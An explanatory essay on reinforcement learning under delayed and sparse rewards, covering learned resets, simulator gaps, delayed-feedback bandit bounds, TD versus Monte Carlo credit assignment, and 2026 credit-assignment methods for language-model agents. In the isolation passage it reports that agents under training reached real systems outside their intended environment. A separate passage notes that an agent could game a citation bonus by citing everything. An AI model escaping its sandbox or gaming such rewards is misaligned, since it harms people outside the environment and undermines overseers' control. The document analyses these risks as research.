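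In these experiments, the agent plans its way back using a model of the terrain. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns to return by practice. One policy attempts the task and a second, the reset policy, tries to restore the starting state. Before each action, the reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the agent cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. A person has to step in only if the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row.

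In a small grid world, raising the threshold for cancelling from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck reached the same reward as standard training with half the manual resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as standard training and earned a higher reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the runner benefited from spending less time in places it could not recover from.

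This worked only if the estimates were reasonably accurate. Eysenbach and colleagues normally used 20 value networks and cancelled an action if any of them gave a low estimate. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still required many manual resets.

Both approaches are appealing because they test whether the agent got back to where it started, which it can check quickly, instead of whether it caused harm, which may take months to find out. But a robot can injure someone and then return to its starting position. Ray and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that a ban on irreversible actions rules out good ones as well as bad. For example, it would stop a surgeon from removing a tumor, because the removal can't be undone.

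Learned resets also fail to prevent the first mistake. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The Mars rover avoids some first mistakes because it can measure slopes from a distance, but few hazards are as easy to see in advance as craters.

### The gap between simulator and world

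The experiments above all ran in simulation. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that many real systems have no good simulator. Some, such as the cooling plant of a data center, are too complex to model well. Others vary too much to model case by case, and much of what matters is invisible, such as wear in a motor or the mental state of a user. For this reason, Ray and colleagues expect problems centered on human-AI interaction to move training from simulators into the real world.

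Keeping harm below a limit in a simulator does not guarantee that it will stay below that limit in the real world. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a robot may learn to take corners at a speed that makes it slip in an actual building. Another million episodes on the same simulated floor would not fix this, because they would only make the estimates for that floor more precise.

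Varying the simulator can make a policy less dependent on one version of the world. *Safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that disturbs a robot's controls, measurements and inertia so that researchers can compare how well different methods cope. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a more pessimistic approach, in which the learner maximizes its return in the worst of a set of possible environments. Both approaches help with the differences that researchers thought to include.

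Isolation can fail too. A simulated robot can't knock over a real vase, but an AI agent that practices on a computer uses software that works the same way on real systems, so its isolation depends on the restrictions around it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which agents under training or test had reached real systems outside their intended environment. Once that happens, the speed and scale that make practice productive also multiply the harm. A thousand copies of the agent with the bad habit would take 500 harmful actions a minute, so even a warning after one minute would come too late to prevent the first 500.

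## What does a late reward cost the learner?

Late reporting of a reward affects the decisions the learner makes while it waits, and a long chain of actions before the reward makes it harder to tell which actions mattered.

### Results that arrive late

Researchers isolate the effect of delayed rewards with the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of k actions. Each pick earns a reward but doesn't change the rewards available later. Researchers usually measure the learner's shortfall as *regret*, the total reward the best single action would have earned over all n rounds minus the learner's total.

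Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two layouts. With layout A, 30% of visitors sign up, and with layout B 20% do. The learner doesn't know this, and each result reaches it 1,000 visitors late. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, analyzed a standard method, UCB1, for such cases. It scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as results accumulate, and it picks the action with the highest score. If results are late, it uses those that have arrived. Its expected regret is at most

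Σ (8 ln n / Δ + 3.5Δ) + Σ ΔG

where the sums run over the worse actions, Δ is the gap between an action and the best one, and G is the expected peak number of missing results for that action. Here Δ is 0.1 and G is at most 1,000, so the delay adds at most 100 lost sign-ups. The website would lose the same number by showing layout B to all 1,000 visitors who came before the first result.

The website incurs this extra regret only once because the sign-up rates are fixed, so any result for layout A is as informative as another. Joulani and colleagues use this fact in a second method, which stores results in a separate queue for each action and passes them to an ordinary bandit algorithm that runs as if there were no delay. The extra regret comes from rounds in which the queue the algorithm needs is empty and the learner has to repeat an action to refill it.

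This argument fails if visitors' tastes change, because a result from last week may then mislead. The theory of *adversarial* bandits covers this case by assuming nothing about how rewards vary from round to round. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, give a method whose regret is at most

4√(kn) + √(8D ln k)

where D is the total delay, summed over all rounds. The table applies both formulas to the website, with D set to 1,000 for each visitor.

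| Sign-up rates | Visitors | Regret bound, no delay | Regret bound, delay of 1,000 | Added by delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100,000 | 920 | 1,020 | 100 |
| Fixed | 10 million | 1,290 | 1,390 | 100 |
| Changing | 100,000 | 1,800 | 25,300 | 23,500 |
| Changing | 10 million | 17,900 | 253,400 | 235,500 |

These are upper limits, and actual losses may be much smaller. When rates change, the limit on sign-ups lost to delay grows tenfold as the number of visitors grows a hundredfold. The learner still improves, since the limit per visitor falls from 0.25 to 0.025 sign-ups.

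No algorithm can avoid this growth. Zimmert and Seldin summarize the argument, which goes back to earlier work on fixed delays. If the rewards change only once every d rounds, where d is the delay, the learner gets no feedback on a block of d rounds until the block is over. The n rounds then amount to n/d decisions, each with rewards d times as large, so regret grows at least as fast as d√((n/d) ln k), which equals √(dn ln k).

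Joulani and colleagues concluded that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems, although they had no matching lower bound for bandits. Their bound is on the order of √(dkn). With 100 actions, the delay term in Zimmert and Seldin's bound is about a fifth as large, ignoring constants.

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm doesn't need to know the delays in advance. It counts the missing results and takes smaller steps as the count grows, much as smaller steps stopped the safety multiplier from swinging. A refined version stops counting extremely late results, so a few visitors who never report back can't slow learning as a whole.

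A designer may not know whether the rewards will stay fixed. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) adjusts Zimmert and Seldin's method to give guarantees in both cases. The adjusted method has a weaker guarantee when rewards are fixed, because one of its delay terms grows with d/Δ instead of dΔ. At a gap (Δ) of 0.1, that term is 100 times as large before constants. With fixed rewards, the regret added by delay still doesn't grow with the number of rounds, and *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes this as the general difference between fixed and adversarial rewards.

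All these formulas measure delay in decisions, not days. A clinical trial that enrolls three patients a month and waits six months for each outcome has about 18 results outstanding. A website with a million visitors a day and a one-day delay has about a million outstanding. By this measure, the delay does very little harm to the trial, whose problem is that it produces only 36 results a year.

Much of this also holds for multi-step problems in which the feedback on a whole episode arrives several episodes late. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) studies a family of algorithms that, like UCB1, favor actions whose value is still uncertain. It finds that delay increases the regret by a separate term that depends on the expected delay, the length of an episode and the numbers of states and actions.

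Results for changing environments took longer. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proved a regret bound of order (K + D)^(2/3) for a learner that sees only the losses from its own actions, where K is the number of episodes and D is the total delay across them. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (2022) reduced this to √(K + D). For a million episodes, with feedback on each arriving 1,000 episodes late, the older bound is about 1,000,000 and the newer one about 32,000, ignoring constants.

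*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) cites a lower bound of order H√(SAK) + H√D for episodes of H steps with S states and A actions. As in the bandit formula, delay adds a separate term. The other term counts every state separately, so we can infer little from the result about a neural network that generalizes across images or text.

### Temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning

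Now suppose the reward arrives promptly but only after many actions. An agent walks down a corridor of 20 states and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the last one. Its estimate of every state's value starts at 0. One-step *temporal-difference* (TD) learning, the simplest relative of the rule behind TD-Gammon, moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state:

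V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In the first episode only the last state's estimate changes, because every other state is followed by one with an estimate of 0. Each further episode carries the reward back by one more state. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the estimates for the five states nearest the reward are:

| After episode | Last state | 2nd from end | 3rd from end | 4th from end | 5th from end |
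|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

*Monte Carlo* learning waits until the episode ends, then moves the estimate for every visited state toward the actual return. In the corridor, all 20 estimates rise to 0.5 after one episode. AlphaZero learns its value estimate this way, and GRPO also relies on actual outcomes.

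The disadvantage of Monte Carlo learning is that the return includes everything that happened later, whether or not the action had anything to do with it. Suppose one action earns 1 more than another on average, and the noise in each trial has variance σ². After n trials of each action, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2σ²/n). For the true difference of 1 to equal two standard errors, n must be 8σ²:

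- If the only noise is the action's own, with variance 1, the learner needs about 8 trials per action.
- If 100 irrelevant steps follow and each adds independent noise of variance 1, the total variance is 101 and the learner needs about 800 trials per action.

Even then, the measured difference will be less than two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 16 trials per action without the extra steps and 1,600 with them.

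By contrast, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the game is. A long game can still slow learning, because each move may have only a small effect on the result. If a better move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the same calculation gives 8 × 0.25/0.01² = 20,000 games per move. An agent built on a language model can face the same difficulty, because it may take thousands of actions before anyone checks its work.

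TD learning avoids much of this noise. If both actions lead to the same next state, a one-step learner adds the same estimate to each, so the noise from the 100 later steps cancels and about 8 trials are enough. But the estimate may be wrong, and its error then passes to every state that relies on it. With a late reward, estimates for early states stay wrong until repeated updates have carried the reward back to them. Choosing between the two methods therefore means trading off *bias*, a systematic error, against *variance*, the scatter caused by noise.

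With *eligibility traces*, the learner keeps a trace for each state, which rises when the agent visits the state and is then multiplied by γλ at every step. When a reward differs from what the learner expected, the learner corrects every recently visited state in proportion to its trace. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, setting it to 1 gives something close to Monte Carlo, and values in between give a mix of the two. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, a state 20 steps before the reward gets 12% of the correction and a state 100 steps before it gets less than 0.003%. Raising λ to 0.99 increases the share at 100 steps to 37%, but also adds more noise from later steps to each state's updates.

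### Is the slowdown exponential?

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) claims that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay, but its theorem is about the size of the corrections. The first correction to a state's value shrinks exponentially with the state's distance from the reward. With eligibility traces, it shrinks as (γλ)^k over k steps.

Learning can be much faster than the first corrections suggest, because later ones can be much larger. In the corridor, the state farthest from the reward first changes in episode 20, by about one millionth, but by episode 39 its estimate is 0.5, half the true value. The number of episodes needed to get halfway is roughly the corridor's length divided by α, so it grows roughly linearly with length, not exponentially.

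Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown depends on the conditions. They cite earlier work in which learning is exponentially slow if the learning rate falls as 1/i at the i-th update. In the same work, the growth is "superquadratic" for a fixed learning rate and an agent that always follows the same path. Their own claim is about agents that follow random paths. Such an agent may rarely repeat a route, so the reward has fewer chances to travel back along it, but their theorem doesn't show that the total learning time must be exponential.

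### How RUDDER redistributes the reward

RUDDER replaces the late reward with a series of immediate ones. It estimates the expected return after each action and pays the agent the change in that estimate:

reward for step t = q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Here q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s. For a task that ends in success or failure, q is the probability of success. Suppose q is 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 after four successive actions, and the attempt then fails. The actions receive rewards of 0.5, 0, 0.3 and −0.6, and a final correction of −0.2 brings the total to 0, the actual return.

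The total reward for each episode stays the same, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues can prove that the best policies do too, even if the estimates are poor. If the estimates are perfect, the expected sum of future rewards is zero at every step, so the learner can compare actions by their average immediate rewards and doesn't have to pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

To estimate the expected return, RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict an episode's final return after each step. This turns credit assignment into a prediction problem whose answers are known from finished episodes. The last state may show how much the agent has collected, so the network could predict the return from that state alone. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the differences between successive states, so that it has to detect important events as they happen.

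The network still has to learn from the same late and noisy returns. Redistribution helps when outcomes depend on recognizable events that recur across episodes. If they don't, the network's errors become false rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues mention this risk and add that the method may not help when rewards are prompt and that the network has trouble with very long sequences.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" tests its method on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid and only the first two matter. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 at once and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 at once and nothing later. RUDDER learned the better opening faster than two methods with eligibility traces and than several forms of reward shaping, which adds hints to the reward. It was also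 the fastest on the other two tasks. The gap widened with the delay, apparently exponentially, though these tasks favored RUDDER by design.

The test on 52 Atari video games was less one-sided. PPO with RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and slower on 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23, a split that chance could easily produce. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report considerable gains on four games they selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling. These results, averaged over three training runs, support a benefit for games with long delays more than a general one.

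*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods that simplified the idea. One fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return, another gives every step an equal share of the return, and a third fits the return from a random sample of steps to reduce computation.

### The same task with prompt and late rewards

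Comparing different games can't show how much harm the delay itself does. Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021), in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, held the task fixed and changed only when the reward arrived. Their agent crossed a 14-by-7 grid with five squares worth +1 and four worth −1. It received the rewards either immediately or as one sum at the end. In a third version, a neural network called InferNet divided the sum among the steps. InferNet learns a reward for each combination of state and action by minimizing

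(late reward − sum of inferred rewards)²

Sanz Ausin and colleagues first used Q-learning, a one-step TD method. It solved the task with immediate rewards and did equally well with InferNet's rewards, but it did no better than moving at random when the rewards came late, as a single sum. A learner with eligibility traces made some progress from the late sum, though less than from immediate rewards.

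Slow transmission probably explains only part of Q-learning's failure. The late reward depended on everything the agent had collected. If the state recorded only the agent's position, a one-step rule couldn't distinguish two routes after they met at the same square, so it couldn't credit the choice that separated them, however long the agent trained. Eligibility traces connect the reward to the route the agent took, which may be why they helped.

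Learning from inferred rewards took more data than learning from immediate ones. When Sanz Ausin and colleagues trained Q-learning on a fixed set of random episodes, it needed about 10 episodes to find the best policy with immediate rewards and around 150 with rewards inferred by InferNet.

Sanz Ausin and colleagues tested InferNet on 40 Atari games. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained on the late reward in 32 games, and matched or beat agents trained on immediate rewards in 8. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, InferNet agents matched or beat the immediate-reward agents in 23 games. InferNet smooths out noise by fitting one reward function to many episodes, and the immediate-reward agents had no such filter, so late feedback is unlikely to be better in itself.

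### When only the outcome is visible

These experiments don't show how many episodes a learner needs in general if it sees only the total. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a suitable algorithm needs at most about

C × d × H³ / ε²

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, d is roughly the number of parameters the learner has to fit, and ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one, with the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the bound, and doubling the length of the episode multiplies it by eight if the rest stays the same.

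The *coverability* C measures how widely policies spread over the possible states. It is small if most policies pass through similar states. In a branching tree where each of 20 steps offers two choices and no branches rejoin, C is 2²⁰, or about a million, so the bound is of little use.

When C is moderate, Chen and colleagues' bound is within a factor of about H of the bound for a comparable algorithm that sees a reward at every step. For a 100-step episode, receiving only the total reward at the end therefore makes the guarantee up to about 100 times worse, but not exponentially worse. They prove a similar bound for a learner that is told only which of two episodes a judge prefers, provided the preferences follow a standard statistical model based on a single underlying reward.

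To get information about single steps, the algorithm follows its current policy for the first h steps and a fixed fallback policy for the rest, and repeats this for every h. It also chooses its reward and value estimates together and favors optimistic combinations, so it keeps testing actions that might be better.

Fitting the rewards first and optimizing afterwards can fail, as a two-step example from Chen and colleagues shows. The first step earns the same whatever the agent does, and the second offers actions A and B. Two explanations are possible:

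| | First step | Second step, A | Second step, B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent that has tried only B has always received 0.39, which fits both rows. If it settles on the false rewards, it rates B higher, so it never tries A and never corrects the mistake. Occasional random actions would expose the error in this small example, but they are less reliable when reaching the informative action takes a long, unlikely sequence of actions. RUDDER and InferNet also estimate rewards from totals and pass them to a separate learner.

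Chen and colleagues also construct a problem with only two steps in which seeing just the total is exponentially worse. The agent must find a hidden direction v in a space of d dimensions. Its first action is to name a direction a from a list of candidates, and x measures how well a matches v, up to a maximum of 1 for an exact match. The two rewards are

first step: (bonus + x + 1)/3

second step: (1 − x)/3

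where the bonus is zero unless a is v itself. An agent that sees both rewards can use x as a guide, like a player who hears "warmer" or "colder", and needs a number of episodes that grows roughly with d². But when the rewards are added together, x cancels:

total = 2/3 + bonus/3

Every wrong guess now has the same expected total reward, so the agent has to try the candidates more or less one by one. In 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million of them.

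This result is consistent with the general bound because the coverability in this problem equals the number of candidates. An agent that sees each reward can avoid this difficulty, since it learns something from every guess about directions it hasn't tried. The construction is artificial, with rewards that cancel exactly, but it shows that the number of steps alone doesn't determine how much harder learning is when the agent sees only the outcome, since two steps are enough for the worst case.

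## How much harder is it to train on tasks that take hours?

Developers often train language-model agents on a single pass-or-fail result per attempt. At each step, the agent reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a command, and reads the result. After dozens or hundreds of steps, it stops or reaches a limit, and a checker returns 1 or 0. GRPO then gives every token in the attempt the same score.

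Suppose a coding agent edits the wrong file, undoes the edit and fixes the real bug much later. GRPO gives the wrong edit the same credit as the fix, which is +1.73 if two of eight attempts pass the tests. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out a second problem: GRPO measures every step against the average success rate from the start of the task. An agent may reach a point from which it would succeed 95% of the time and then ruin the attempt with one careless command. That command gets the same −0.58 as every sensible step before it.

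### One bit per attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord framed this in terms of information in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, the information gained from a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and every token carries information. Ord estimates that a token carries at most about 16 bits, and about 3 late in training.

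Reinforcement learning gets at most one bit of information from a whole attempt. For a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord estimates that OpenAI's o3 model needed about a million output tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. By these figures, a token of pre-training text provides about three million times as much information as a token of the agent's output on one of these tasks.

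Dwarkesh Patel, on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast, adds that most attempts yield much less than one bit. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 0.1%, a failure is almost certain, so it provides only about 0.0014 bits of information. A success provides about 10 bits but happens once in a thousand attempts, so the average is 0.011 bits per attempt.

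| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Groups of eight with both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 680 | 0.08% |

GRPO learns only from the mixed groups in the last column. At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 attempts to get a mixed group, or about a billion tokens if each attempt uses a million. Patel notes that the updates are also erratic, because long stretches of almost no signal end in a sudden large update.

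Patel argues that training spends most of its time at low success rates. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computing, going from 0.001% to 0.01% takes as much as going from 1% to 10%, and the verdicts are informative only near the end. This assumes the model starts with almost no ability. In practice, developers pre-train it first, which raises the success rate to a level where verdicts are informative. Patel thinks this is why reinforcement learning works on language models at all.

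### Bits and useful learning

The count of bits is an upper limit, and Ord notes that a learner may fall well short of it in either kind of training. The bits also differ in value. Much of what a model can learn from internet text is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while a verdict on a task concerns something the developer wants the model to do. Patel concedes this too and adds that written text rarely contains the reasoning that could help a model notice and correct its own mistakes.

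A single bit can also have large effects if the model already has the relevant skill. Suppose that in half of its attempts, an agent runs the tests before submitting its work. A few dozen verdicts may be enough to show that running the tests helps, and training can then make it a habit. Teaching the agent a programming language it has never seen would take far more information.

Partial scores raise the limit. Grading each attempt at the earlier coding task by how many of the 14 requirements it met would give up to log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine-grained score.

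The agent also gets information about its environment from every search result and error message, and Ord's one bit doesn't include any of this. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who learns a great deal from a failed company, but very little of it from the fact that it failed. Standard GRPO training makes almost no use of such information, so the limit comes partly from the training method.

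Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in depth. He expects models trained this way to improve on the tasks developers choose, but to gain fewer unplanned abilities than earlier models did from pre-training.

### Ord's forecast and the progress of 2026

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked for the effect in OpenAI's published charts. o1's score on a set of contest maths problems rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computing to answer. He concludes that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computing to answer.

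Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value while it was a tiny part of the training budget. Once it costs as much as pre-training, scaling it up another tenfold multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected that this scaling would bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before it became too expensive.

Progress since then has been fast. The research organization METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

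These results count against a strong version of the argument, that tasks of several hours would soon be out of reach. They don't refute the forecast by Ord, who left room for further gains and expected models to improve by using more computing per task. METR's figure measures what a model can do, not the length of the tasks it trained on. A model might learn from short tasks and generalize to long ones, or its developers might use partial scores or better pre-training. Without published figures for how much each contributed, we can't infer from the progress of 2026 how efficiently models learn from a verdict on a long task.

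### Does the cost grow in proportion to the length?

Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman studied the effect of length more directly in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They found that performance, measured on a suitable scale, follows a power law in model size and the amount of experience. They then varied the horizon in a toy environment built from images of handwritten digits, which mostly changed the law's coefficient and left its exponent nearly the same. If this holds elsewhere, a longer horizon multiplies the experience needed by a factor that stays roughly the same as the model improves.

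The size of that factor depends on how noise builds up. As the trial counts for Monte Carlo learning showed, each later step adds noise to the return, on top of noise that doesn't depend on the horizon. The experience needed should then be a constant plus an amount proportional to the horizon. If the constant equals the amount added by ten steps, going from 1 step to 10 raises the requirement from 11 units to 20, a factor of 1.8, while going from 100 steps to 1,000 raises it from 110 to 1,010, a factor of 9.2.

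Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system. It made the simpler assumption that the computing required is proportional to the *effective horizon length*, which Cotra defined as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a change to the model has improved or worsened its performance. Training with a horizon of an hour therefore takes 3,600 times as much computing as training with a horizon of a second. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), so the choice of horizon can change the estimate by a factor of up to a billion.

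The two approaches nearly agree for long horizons, where the proportional part dominates. For short horizons, Cotra's assumption overstates how much harder training gets as the horizon grows. Her horizon can also differ from the task's duration, since an agent that works for eight hours and gets a reliable score every minute could have an effective horizon of minutes.

Labelling digits also doesn't require finding a sequence of actions that works at all, which is one of the main difficulties of long tasks. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from mistakes completes 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. The success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps, and the information per attempt falls with it. Proportional growth is therefore plausible only if something, such as pre-training or easier starting points, keeps the success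 rate up.

Later work hasn't settled how difficulty grows with task length. The 2025 guarantee for learning from outcomes alone grows with the cube of the number of steps, but it is an upper bound, and real learners may need far less. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that a single verdict often becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by constructing signals for individual steps. It lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

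### Dividing one verdict among the steps

Some researchers train a separate model to score each step. Several methods from 2026 skip this extra training and compute step scores from the attempts that GRPO already collects. Most of their tests use two benchmarks. In ALFWorld, an agent does simulated household chores through text commands, with a limit of 50 steps. In WebShop, it searches an online store for a product that fits a description and buys it, usually within 15 steps.

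Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses hindsight. After a successful attempt, it gives the model the outcome and computes how probable each action now looks. An action that becomes more likely once the outcome is known probably helped to bring it about, so it gets extra credit. In theory, the right measure is

ρ = P(action | state, success) / P(action | state)

HCAPO replaces the denominator with the average hindsight probability over all steps in the attempt. If opening the fridge has a hindsight probability of 0.9 and the average is 0.6, its ratio is 1.5. A weakness of this shortcut is that an obvious action the model would have taken anyway also gets a high ratio. HCAPO also removes negative corrections from successful attempts, so the coding agent's wrong edit would keep its +1.73 while more useful steps gained credit.

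Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that the exact ratio can be simpler to calculate. If an action always leads to the same next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule gives

ρ = P(success | next state) / P(success | current state)

GraphHCA merges the eight attempts at a task into one map, in which attempts that reached the same state share a point. It estimates the chance of success from each point, with a small discount for every extra step, and scores an action by the change in the logarithm of that chance. An action that raises the chance from 25% to 50% scores +0.69, and one that lowers it from 25% to 12.5% scores −0.69. GraphHCA then compares this score with those of other actions taken from the same state. RUDDER similarly scores actions by differences in expected return, but it has to train a network to estimate them.

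GraphHCA can give credit to a good step in a failed attempt if another attempt passed through the same state and succeeded. If no other attempt visited that state, it uses the score for the whole attempt. It is therefore best suited to small, predictable environments, unlike a live website, where the same click may lead to different pages on different days.

*GACA* starts from GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares actions taken from matching observations in different attempts. These comparisons are precise but noisy, since few attempts share an observation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how GACA mixes them with the score for the whole attempt. The weight on the step comparison is

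λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

where c measures how improbable the model's response was, relative to the average response in that attempt. An average response gets a weight of 0.75, and one that is twice as surprising gets 1. The reasoning is that a model tends to be unsure at points where it has a real choice to make.

GACA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling GACA's weights among the steps of each attempt lowered its result to 88.5%, so it matters which steps receive which weights.

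Long attempts can overflow the amount of text a model can read, so the agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent itself cite the earlier steps that supplied crucial evidence. A model could exploit this by citing everything, so the method checks the citations against the other attempts in the group. A step gets a larger bonus if at least two successful attempts cite a similar step and no failed attempt does. It gets no bonus if both successful and failed attempts cite it, and an extra penalty if failed attempts cite it repeatedly and no successful attempt does.

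### Starting near the goal

Better credit assignment doesn't help if every attempt fails. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Depth Before Breadth* by starting the agent near the end of a recorded successful attempt. Once it succeeds often enough from there, they move the start back a few steps and repeat. This keeps the success rate in the range where verdicts are informative. In one experiment, after 60 training steps, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time when it started with about 60% of the task left.

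The method also splits each attempt into an opening and a finish. The agent tries eight short openings, then tries two finishes from each distinct point it reaches. An opening earns credit if it leads to a point from which the agent succeeds more often than average, and a finish earns credit if it does better than the other finish from the same point. Once the agent can solve the task from the original start, training moves on to situations outside the recorded attempts.

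On WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, moving the start backward gave a success rate of 68.8%. Adding the second phase raised it to 74.7%, and splitting the credit in both phases raised it to 80.2%. The method needs recorded successes and the ability to restart from the middle of a task. Restarting is easy in a simulator but often impossible once an agent has sent an email or changed a customer's account.

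### How large are the gains?

The table shows the success rates, in percent, that each method's paper reports for GRPO and then for the method. All the models are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 72.8 → 87.0 | 77.6 → 91.4 | 56.8 → 68.5 | 66.1 → 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 71.1 → 95.7 | 73.4 → 96.9 | 64.1 → 81.3 | 75.4 → 82.4 |
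| GACA | 72.8 → 96.9 | 77.6 → 98.2 | 56.8 → 81.0 | 66.1 → 83.6 |
| Start near the goal | 72.8 → 90.1 | 77.6 → 96.1 | 56.8 → 80.2 | 66.1 → 82.6 |

The gains over GRPO range from 7 to 25 points, but the baselines are inconsistent. For the larger model on WebShop, GRPO scores 66.1% in three of the papers and 75.4% in the fourth. That difference is bigger than HCAPO's gain, and HCAPO's score of 73.8% is below 75.4%. With the larger model, HCAPO beats GiGPO by at most one point. GACA's results come from one training run per model, and its ALFWorld figure for the smaller model comes from the best checkpoint of a 300-update run. After 150 updates, the length of GraphHCA's runs, that model had reached 92.2%.

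Yin and colleagues tested *Self-Credit* on a harder benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. With it, Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 40.6% and 47.0%, compared with 27.7% and 33.3% for GRPO. Part of this gain comes from the summaries, which GRPO lacked. The best competing method scored 32.1% and 41.4%, so *Self-Credit* led it by 8.5 and 5.6 points, or about seven and five of the 83 test questions.

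Experiments by Yin and colleagues also suggest that success on ALFWorld may not carry over to other tasks. GiGPO beats GRPO by about 13 points on ALFWorld with the larger model. But when they used GiGPO to train a small Gemma model for web research, the model's score on the GAIA benchmark fell from 23.4% to 13.3%, while GRPO raised it to 34.3% and *Self-Credit* to 39.2%. One likely reason is that two attempts at an open-ended search seldom pass through the same state.

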